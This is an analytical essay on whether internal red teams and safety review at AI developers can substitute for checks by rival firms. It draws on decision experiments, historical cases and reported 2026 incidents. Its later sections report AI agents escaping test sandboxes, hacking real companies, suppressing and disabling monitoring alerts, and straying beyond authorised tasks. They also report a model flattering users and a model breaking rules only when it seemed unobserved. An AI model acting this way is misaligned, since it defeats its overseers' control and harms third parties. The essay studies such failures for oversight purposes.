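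If each method has an independent 25% chance of working, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the five firms succeeds, compared with 25% for the mixed firm. Even if the mixed firm's debates produced a plan with a 50% chance, the firm would still do worse. This assumes that 20 people are enough to give a method a fair trial and, like Kitcher's model, that everyone can recognise a success.

Splitting the mixed firm into five smaller mixed firms might not help. If each hired four supporters of every method and chose its plan in the same way, all five could pick the same plan. Always choosing the best-looking plan may also have a drawback. In simulations by the philosopher Jingyi Wu, groups whose members each copied a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one they knew (*Better than best*, 2024).

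On the other hand, uniform firms are likely to be bad at criticising their own plans, because everyone there believes in the firm's method. In the two-level model above, a mixed staff could lower f, the chance that all of a firm's teams miss a flaw for a shared reason. But if mixed firms all settle on the same plan, they could raise a, the chance that the whole industry misses it. Variety inside a firm is therefore more useful for finding faults in a plan, while keeping alternative plans going depends more on variety between firms.

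Defenders of internal review can reasonably reply that a firm doesn't have to choose a single plan. It can fund five teams with five methods, get the same 76% chance of success, and let each team build on the others' partial results. Each team would probably need to do its own hiring and training, or all five would soon learn the same code. Letting like-minded people stick together might even help. In a simulation from the research project SCOOP, team members who preferred to talk to people like themselves disagreed for longer, which gave useful information more time to come out and led to better decisions. But Fazelpour and Rubin (2022), in *Diversity and homophily in social networks*, found that the effect of such preferences depends on how people are similar and which outcome we care about.

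A single firm's managers can close all of its alternative teams at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that they will put everybody on the most promising method and drop the other four. The chance that the alternatives still exist after three years is then 51%. If four rival firms each pursue one of the alternatives instead, and each has a separate 20% chance per year of switching to the most promising method, the average number of alternatives that survive three years is the same, about two. But the chance that at least one survives rises to 94%, because all four firms would have to switch for none to survive. Guaranteed budgets for the alternative teams would narrow this gap, and so would a tendency among the rivals to copy the market leader.

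## Do red teams and organised dissent correct a group's errors?

If a firm's staff have come to think alike, its managers can still order some of them to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup proposes a plan, another looks for everything wrong with it, and the group then revises the plan or drops it. This works well when the plan rests on weak reasoning or untested assumptions. But the critic doesn't have to offer a better plan, so the group may just repair a bad one.

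In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups develop rival plans from opposing assumptions and debate them before the whole group decides. It is useful when a group has never seriously considered an alternative. *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)* (Roberto, 2001) describes a class in which business students first decide by consensus and then try either dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy.

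An independent red team works apart from the people who made the plan, examines the evidence or the system itself, and reports to someone who can act on the result. It can therefore discover facts that nobody in the original group knew. At Anthropic, a red team could have checked whether the test machines were offline, while a devil's advocate might have asked how anyone knew that they were.

### Experiments with assigned disagreement

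In a much-cited 1986 study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of four business students analyse a company's problems by consensus, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. Judges rated the assumptions and recommendations of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups above those of the consensus groups, and rated the dialectical inquiry groups' assumptions highest. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

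In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) also found that groups using either conflict method made better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone. This is a fairly weak test, since a group could pass it by adopting its best member's plan.

Later experiments gave less consistent results. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, objected that the 1986 study depended on judges' opinions, and repeated the design with a computerised business game. They divided sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers among the three methods and a control condition. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent the most on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko treated as a sign of long-term planning. This time people were more satisfied with the two conflict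 methods than with consensus. But spending more on research doesn't prove that a decision was right, and each method had only two groups of managers.

*A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies and Their Effects* (Robertson, 2002) studied twelve groups of six students and found no significant difference between the strategies in decision quality, conflict or commitment. With so few groups, the study was likely to detect only a very large effect.

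Overall, the experiments favour assigned disagreement over none. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis among the evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. They warn that the disagreement may not be the cause, because both methods also impose an orderly procedure on the discussion. The alternative against which the methods are tested can also be weak. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe earlier research as showing that both do better than relying on expert advice without any conflict.

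Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of this research. The experiments tended to favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that leaders took part in the process in the organisations but not in the experiments. This matters for AI developers because their employees may have to criticise a plan made by the person who decides on promotions, a risk that students in a laboratory don't face. Chanin and Simko doubted that many people in a company would be willing to attack a plan by arguing for its complete opposite.

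### Pretending to disagree

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that assigned critics were a poor substitute for real ones. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of two experiments testing this. In the first, which began in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum. The experimenters had scripted the comments that participants read, so that one supposed group member either agreed with the others or argued for a high sum. The argument for a high sum was worded the same in groups where this person seemed to believe it and in groups where the experimenter had openly asked them to play devil's advocate.

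Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides more evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the view they already held, even though the method is meant to make people question that view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. They either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned argument, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions, even though the advocate who agreed with the assigned argument held the same view as the sincere dissenter and used the same words. One possible reason is that people see less point in engaging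 with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot hope to persuade them.

These experiments measured what people thought and how many good solutions they suggested, but not whether a group reached the right decision. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment with Waddell and Yoon in which groups tried to solve a mystery. Groups did much better when one member had to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. The findings are compatible, because in a mystery of this kind different people have different clues, and a persistent questioner can bring them out even if nobody thinks the questions are sincere.

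Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real and assigned disagreement in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into 67 groups of three. In some groups all three already favoured the same option, and in others one person favoured a different option from the other two. Some groups of each sort also used devil's advocacy. The researchers then tested whether the groups preferred to read information that supported their favourite option. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising their research on this bias, report that devil's advocacy reduced it, but by less than real disagreement did. Confidence explained an important part of the result, presumably because people who see a colleague disagree feel less sure and look harder for contrary evidence.

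A firm can use this result without involving any other developer. Before a review, it could privately ask its staff what they think of a plan and put those who object on the review team. If nobody objects, the firm has to either ask someone to pretend to disagree or find a real dissenter elsewhere.

### When each person knows something different

A 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether real disagreement leads to correct answers. Groups of three students had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only six points per candidate, selected so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. A group could find the right answer only by combining what its members knew.

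| What members favoured before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They favoured different wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| One favoured the right candidate, the others didn't | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One of the groups that agreed compared preferences, found that they matched, and chose their candidate without mentioning any of the facts.

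The difference between 7% and 26% barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random because each group needed a particular mix of opinions. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985 found no such benefit. Groups with opposing factions solved the problem 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups without them.

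We can also use the table to estimate what a firm loses when its staff all start with the same view. In a pretest, 83 students read the partial information on their own, and 11% chose the best candidate. A group of three drawn from that pool would have about a 29% chance of including at least one person who was right, and about an 8% chance of all favouring the same wrong candidate. At the success rates in the table, such groups would choose correctly about 35% of the time, five times as often as groups whose members all start out favouring the same wrong candidate.

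Complete information helped groups far more than any kind of disagreement did. This favours internal review, because one firm can give all its reviewers every record it has. The advantage disappears if nobody has looked for the missing fact, as happened with Anthropic's open internet connection.

### Team B and the choice of critics

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts write estimates of Soviet military power to compete with those of government analysts. This was worth trying because official forecasts in the 1960s had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. Three outside panels worked with the agencies' secret evidence. The most famous panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. It is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

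Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. This was a fair challenge, and the kind an adversarial team should raise. But Team B's members shared an assumption too. They wrote in their report that the organisers had deliberately picked people with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies had.

Team B's mistakes tended to overstate the Soviet threat. According to a history of the episode by Anne Cahn, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. When its members found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, they suggested that the Soviet navy might already be using one. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian who had once worked on such estimates, concluded that Team B had wrongly "corrected" the official view on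 several important points, always towards greater danger. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee also criticised the panel for representing only one side of the debate.

A biased rival team can still improve a forecast if its bias is small enough. Suppose the regular analysts' forecast is 10% too low, and the government averages it with a rival team's forecast that is too high. The average is more accurate than the regular analysts' forecast only if the rival team's is less than 30% too high. If the rival team's forecast were about 113% too high, as the one for the Backfire was, the average would be about 51% too high.

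If a developer chooses red team members for one known opinion, they will have a shared source of error. This applies whether they expect disaster or expect the model to be safe, and managers would soon learn to ignore warnings from a team that expects disaster. Two teams with opposite leanings would at least show managers how much the answer depends on who is asked.

### The devil's advocate in Israeli intelligence

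Israeli military intelligence failed to predict the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, and afterwards it set up an office to argue against its own assessments. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, described the office in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its formal design was about as strong as organised dissent gets. Experienced officers with a reputation for original thinking wrote papers that contradicted the prevailing view, and could send them directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers.

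Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023 took Israel by surprise. Israeli media later reported that the head of the office had warned in the preceding weeks that Hamas might start a confrontation. In February 2025 the military published findings from its own inquiries, which blamed a years-old belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a major war. The investigators also found that intelligence officers had not seriously discussed what would follow if they were wrong. If both accounts are right, the military continued to hold this belief despite the office's dissent.

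One difficulty is that an office whose job is to disagree will disagree whether or not there is any danger, so its warnings are weak evidence. Suppose commanders think there is a 5% chance of an attack. If the office warns 90% of the time before a real attack and 80% of the time when no attack is coming, its warning should raise their estimate only to 5.6%. If it warned only 10% of the time when no attack was coming, the same warning should raise their estimate to 32%.

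Commanders can therefore have good reason to discount a routine objection that comes without new evidence. This may also help explain Nemeth's results, since a sincere dissenter, unlike an assigned one, shows that someone who has seen the evidence is unconvinced. But superiors can still overrule a warning they believe is sincere. Outsiders can't tell whether the commanders gave this warning too little weight without a record of the office's earlier warnings and how many came true.

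### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that evidence supports a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption seldom notice it. They need criticism from people who don't share it. She set out four conditions a community must meet for such criticism to improve its beliefs, and revised them in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002).

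The community needs *public venues*, recognised places for presenting criticism. It needs *uptake*, which means that beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Critics and defenders need *shared standards* that both can appeal to. Finally, the community needs *tempered equality* of intellectual authority. A view should not win because its supporters have more money or power, although the community may give extra weight to people who know more about the subject.

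Shared standards are the easiest of these for a firm to meet in private. Before a test, it can write down which result would delay a launch, so reviewers and managers don't have to argue about it afterwards. But the same managers can rewrite the standard when a result is inconvenient, and people outside the firm may never find out.

A firm can also achieve uptake. It could record every serious criticism and what changed as a result, which would soon make it obvious if a red team's findings never changed anything. The Israeli office had a venue and direct access to the people in charge, but its criticism apparently got too little uptake when it mattered. Uptake alone isn't enough, though. Team B's pessimism influenced American policy for years, and much of it was wrong.

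An internal forum only partly replaces a public venue. It lets colleagues criticise one another, but it excludes the people most likely to hold different assumptions, whom Longino thinks a community needs. A firm can invite some of them in, but it chooses which ones.

Tempered equality is the hardest condition for a firm to meet, because the people whose plans are under review control pay and promotion. Managers could reduce the problem by giving reviewers fixed terms and having someone outside the project set their pay. They could also collect criticism anonymously, although in a small team the author is often easy to guess. Universities and journals don't fully meet this condition either, since senior scientists influence careers and funding. But a scientist who loses an argument at one university can take it elsewhere, which an employee often can't do when the criticism is based on confidential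 information.

### What AI red teams cover

An AI red team has one great advantage over a devil's advocate because it can make the model fail in front of everyone. If a model breaks a rule during a demonstration, it doesn't matter whether the tester sincerely expected it to. It is harder to tell how many kinds of failure the team never looked for.

A 2024 review by Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that developers use the term "red teaming" for very different exercises. The exercises differed in their purpose, the version of the system tested, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the developer did with the results. Two firms can therefore both report red teaming their models without having made comparable checks.

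The number of testers can also be misleading. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attempts by 324 paid participants to get harmful replies from language models. About 50 participants made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the collection mostly reflects what those 50 thought to try. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. Language models have changed a great deal since then, but there is no obvious reason why testers would now divide the attempts more evenly or reviewers would agree more often about what counts as harm.

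Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to improve on this in 2024 with a method called STAR. They gave testers specific instructions that combined different rules, topics and groups of people, rather than letting them explore freely, and reported that this covered the possible failures better. When two raters disagreed about a reply, a third person weighed their reasons and decided. The instructions make coverage depend less on testers' habits and more on whoever lists the rules, topics and groups, because testers aren't told to look for failures outside that list.

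A firm can estimate how many faults its testers have missed by comparing the findings of two teams that worked separately. Suppose one team finds 30 faults and the other finds 20, with 12 found by both. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults. If it also found 40% of all the faults, there would be 50 in total. The two teams together found 38 different faults, so 12 would remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

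The estimate assumes that a fault one team finds easily is no easier for the other team to find. Teams with the same training and tools tend to find the same obvious faults, so their results overlap more and the estimate of what remains is too low. The calculation would still give 12 if the model had another fifty faults that neither team's methods could reveal.

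## Can an internal team stop a decision its firm wants to make?

A red team that finds a serious fault usually has to persuade somebody else to act on it. The two-level model above omits this step and counts a flaw as caught once any team notices it. In the better of its one-firm cases, five teams notice 93% of flaws. If management acts on only 60% of their warnings, 44% of flaws still get through. Even if the teams noticed every flaw, 40% would get through.

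### How a correct finding can lose

Managers can overrule a red team even when they believe its findings. Suppose the team reports a 15% chance that a model has a fault that would do $1 billion of damage, and delaying the launch to fix it would cost the firm $50 million. The expected damage is $150 million, so the public would want the firm to wait. But if the firm would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its expected loss is $30 million, and launching is cheaper. The public would want a delay whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%, but the firm gains from one only above 25%. If the chance is between those two figures, better detection would not change the firm's decision.

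When a deadline limits testing, a red team's correct suspicion can look unfounded. If a model misbehaves once in 500 runs and the team has time for only 200, it has a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. It will truthfully report no failures in 200 runs, which a manager may read as evidence of safety. The team would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem.

Pay and promotion affect which suspicions people mention. A reviewer who delays a launch over a false alarm has caused a visible loss, while nobody can point to the accident that a correct alarm prevented. Ambitious reviewers may therefore raise only their strongest concerns, and managers who hear few concerns may conclude that the risks are small.

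Findings also lose detail as they move up a company. A tester might write that a model broke a rule in three runs out of a thousand, always when it seemed to think nobody was watching. Her manager shortens this to three in a thousand, and the next manager calls the rate low. Each summary is accurate, but the person who decides on the launch never learns that the model broke the rule only when it seemed to think it was unobserved.

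### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat, a state in western India, required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors worked for outside firms, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. According to 3ie, which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 plants in the sample moved to the new system. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* compares the two systems.

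| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a fee it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Nobody verified the reports | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings |

In the second year, auditors under the new system also earned a bonus for accuracy.

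Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the real share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely record a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile of the old range to roughly the 42nd.

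J-PAL notes that the auditors and the people who checked them used the same technology and procedures, so poor equipment is unlikely to explain the inaccuracies in the old reports. Separate ownership did little to make the auditors honest while the plants could choose and pay them. An internal red team is in an even weaker position, because the firm pays its members' whole salaries.

The Gujarat auditors are an imperfect comparison for safety teams at AI firms, because reporting false numbers is much worse than keeping quiet about a doubt, and because many people who take safety jobs care a great deal about whether the systems are safe. The experiment also changed assignment, payment, checking and the bonus all at once, so it can't show which of them caused most of the effect.

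A firm could copy the checking on its own. If a second group repeated a random 20% of a red team's tests, it would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten misreported results. The payment arrangement is harder to copy, because the firm would still be funding any central pool it set up for its own reviewers. The plants probably also cleaned up because a regulator could punish them once it had honest readings, whereas a red team's results go to the management that wants to launch.

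### The power to say no

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which might have proved that the shuttle was unsafe, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The accident inquiry found that the engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although the normal rule was that somebody had to prove it was safe.

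The Columbia inquiry board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that it found a "broken safety culture" in which cost and schedule took priority over safety, after cuts of 40% to the shuttle's budget and workforce in the 1990s. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board recommended an independent technical authority inside NASA. According to the recommendations, published by the news site Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant exceptions to the technical standards. It would also verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch and decide which events counted as anomalies. The last power matters because foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights and NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance matter. An engineer can hardly stop a launch over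 something the organisation has already classed as routine. The authority would get its money directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs.

All this supports the substitution claim, because the board thought that one organisation could check itself if the checkers had their own budget and the power to refuse. An AI developer could similarly set up a safety office that reports to the board of directors and must approve every launch. It could also tell the office to count all the damage a fault might do, including damage the firm would never pay for. In the example above, the office would then delay a launch once the risk reached 5%, instead of 25%.

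But the directors would give up profit each time the office used that lower threshold, and they could change its instructions or replace its head. NASA did not make its safety work fully independent even after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. It set up a safety office at headquarters, but by 2003 much of its safety work still depended on money from the programmes under review.

### Two launches at OpenAI

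OpenAI has overruled its testers on one occasion and held back a model on another. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In an account published that May, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, so the firm went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

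Commercial pressure may have played a part, but the decision can be explained without it. The testers were relying on an impression, while measurements supported launching. Those measurements were a poor check on this fault, since people tend to like being flattered and none of the launch tests measured flattery. The firm later promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements looked good. Whether the managers were unreasonable at the time depends on how often testers had said the same about updates that turned out fine, which outsiders don't know.

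In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to the Wall Street Journal, in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. An internal finding thus stopped a launch the firm wanted, as defenders of internal review say can happen.

But the decision came after an unusually bad summer. In July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an incident the firm called a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In September California opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the firm. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* adds that on 16 September OpenAI published new rules for disclosing such incidents. A second such accident would have been extremely embarrassing, and a model that strays beyond its assigned tasks is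 clearly at risk of causing one.

We can estimate how much this pressure weakens the evidence. Suppose we start out 50% confident that OpenAI's internal process is strong, and that a firm with a strong process would shelve such a model 90% of the time. If a firm with a weak process would do so only 20% of the time, the decision to shelve the model should raise our confidence to 82%. But if a firm with a weak process would shelve it 70% of the time when under investigation, our confidence should rise only to 56%.

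The two cases also differ in ways unrelated to public pressure. A model that ignores its limits is more dangerous than one that flatters people, and the finding about Astra seems to have come from tests instead of impressions. OpenAI may simply have learned from its mistakes. The delay also did OpenAI little competitive harm, since by late November a later model in the same line, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two strongest available. A more informative case would be a similar finding when public pressure is low and waiting would mean losing the lead. The Columbia board was pessimistic about this sort of restraint. According to Warwick, it had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone.

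A veto over launches would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were still experimental. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports another problem that arose before release. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An internal team therefore needs the power to stop tests, training and the firm's own use of a model. That power is harder to exercise than a launch veto, because customers and journalists notice a missing product but seldom know that a training run should have ended.

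### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All had worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were dismissed, and most of what outsiders know comes from the two sides' public statements.

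The researchers think the firm punished them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator, during its investigation of the attack. He wrote that the firm told him in person that he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In the posts that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the firm was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

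Balesni said the firm told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing. According to the researchers' open letter, as Financial Express reports it, he had kept his superiors informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI told Wang that her offence was reading an executive's email. She said the firm had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

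OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the firm said they did so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that their letter did not mention. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

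There is some evidence for both explanations. OpenAI had let these researchers criticise it in public. The blogger thezvi, who is inclined to believe the researchers, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. A firm that wanted only to silence critics could have acted sooner. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety researchers at once, soon after an investigation that had embarrassed it, and Korbak says it never told him what he had done. Both explanations could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that the firm would have overlooked in someone less troublesome.

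OpenAI holds most of the records that could settle the matter. A company can control information this way without acting in bad faith, because it has good reasons to punish people who mishandle secrets and to keep personnel files private. But the same powers let it remove someone who takes an unwelcome finding to an outside evaluator, and the public would see much the same thing in either case.

The effect on colleagues depends on what they believe about the dismissals, whether or not it is true. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the firm punished the three for talking to METR may not return METR's next call. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as warning that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They also asked the firm for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.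 Such rules would help even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, because staff who don't know what is allowed will tend to avoid even permitted contact. In November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, so at least the feared break with METR did not happen.

### California's lawsuit

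On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over its testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed above safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

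These are one side's claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the firm out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the firm had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November. The following Sunday, Bonta repeated them in his newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, and there was still no sign of a decision.

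The complaint says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and which of the two happened matters a lot for internal review. If staff missed the signs, the firm needed better monitoring or more people looking, but more red teaming would have made little difference if staff saw them and managers carried on. The complaint notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which suggests that people missed the signs, but it also accuses the firm of pressing on despite evidence. An earlier suit by Florida, mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, directly accuses OpenAI of carrying on despite warnings. According to PBS, the state's attorney general said that the firm had suppressed internal safety warnings.

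A trial might show which reading is right, because a court can order a firm to hand over internal messages. But California says OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

Promises to a regulator may not be enough either. The California Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety as it changed its corporate structure. About a year later, the office accused OpenAI of doing the opposite. If the accusation is true, even a commitment to a state government did not give the firm's safety staff enough power to stop the tests. Even if it is false, it shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a firm is keeping such a promise.

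### A pause that depends on competitors

A firm can try to settle these arguments in advance with a rule that stops work automatically. Anthropic had such a rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The firm pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

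The reasoning behind such a condition is understandable. Suppose two firms are equally advanced, and one finds that its safeguards are too weak for its next model. If it pauses for six months and its rival doesn't, the public still faces a model of about the same power at about the same time. The careful firm loses customers, staff and influence over how the industry behaves, and the public may gain little. A firm might also reasonably prefer a modest rule it will follow to a strict one it would abandon under pressure.

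But the new condition takes much of the decision away from the people who examine the model. A red team could show that the safeguards are inadequate, and management could agree, yet the policy would not require a pause unless the company had a significant lead over its competitors. In late November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index, so on any ordinary reading neither had such a lead. Stopping is most expensive in a close race, which is when the old rule mattered most.

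The people Anthropic's rule was meant to restrain were able to rewrite it, which supports critics of internal review. But competition led them to rewrite it, and a firm with no close rivals would have had less reason to. Additional developers can therefore weaken one another's internal checks even while they provide checks of their own. Researchers use models of competitive racing to study when adding developers does more harm than good.

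Some employees seem to have concluded that no single firm could solve the problem. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a petition for slower development. They addressed it to the US government, which could make every firm slow down at once. Wang, who signed the petition, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at the frontier developers.

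## Are separate AI developers independent of one another?

Rivals can make up for a firm's weak internal checks only if they tend to make different mistakes. How much they can help therefore depends on *a*, the chance in the two-level model that the whole industry misses a flaw for a shared reason. Two kinds of evidence bear on the size of *a*: a run of testing accidents at four developers in 2026, and studies of how often different firms' models make the same errors.

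### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's and Meta's accidents, is a start-up in Tel Aviv. It has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* Four of the leading developers have had accidents in its tests.

| Developer | Accident became public | Irregular ran the test or supplied the environment | Unintended internet access | Fictional target shared a real name |
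|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Yes | Yes | In one of three incidents |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 5 August | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Google | 18 September | Yes | Yes | In one of three breaches |

OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet and that the model had mistaken a real website for its fictional target. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) attributes Meta's accident to a configuration error as well. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports Google's confirmation that Irregular had run the test in which its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular said that Gemini wasn't supposed to have internet access either, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

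So the same fault recurred at all four. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario and argued that the cases were not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he told The Record. Anthropic's three incidents also took place in three different fictional scenarios, so one badly chosen company name can't explain them all. We should count every company whose systems a model entered when we measure the harm, but count something close to one error when we judge how independent the developers were.

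None of the four developers seems to have noticed the fault before late July, although some of the tests dated from April and May. The fault may simply have been hard to see, though the delay could also suggest a shared blind spot. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If each developer had a separate 50% chance of noticing the fault, all four would miss it only 6% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, all four would miss it 66% of the time, even if their staff had nothing in common.

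How the fault was discovered is better evidence for having rival developers. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, a contractor to OpenAI, what it had found. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI had not found this incident itself, even though it had just had a serious accident. Its staff were presumably busy with the Hugging Face attack, while Anthropic's could start searching at once. The attack that prompted Anthropic's search was also a different kind of failure, an escape through a software flaw.

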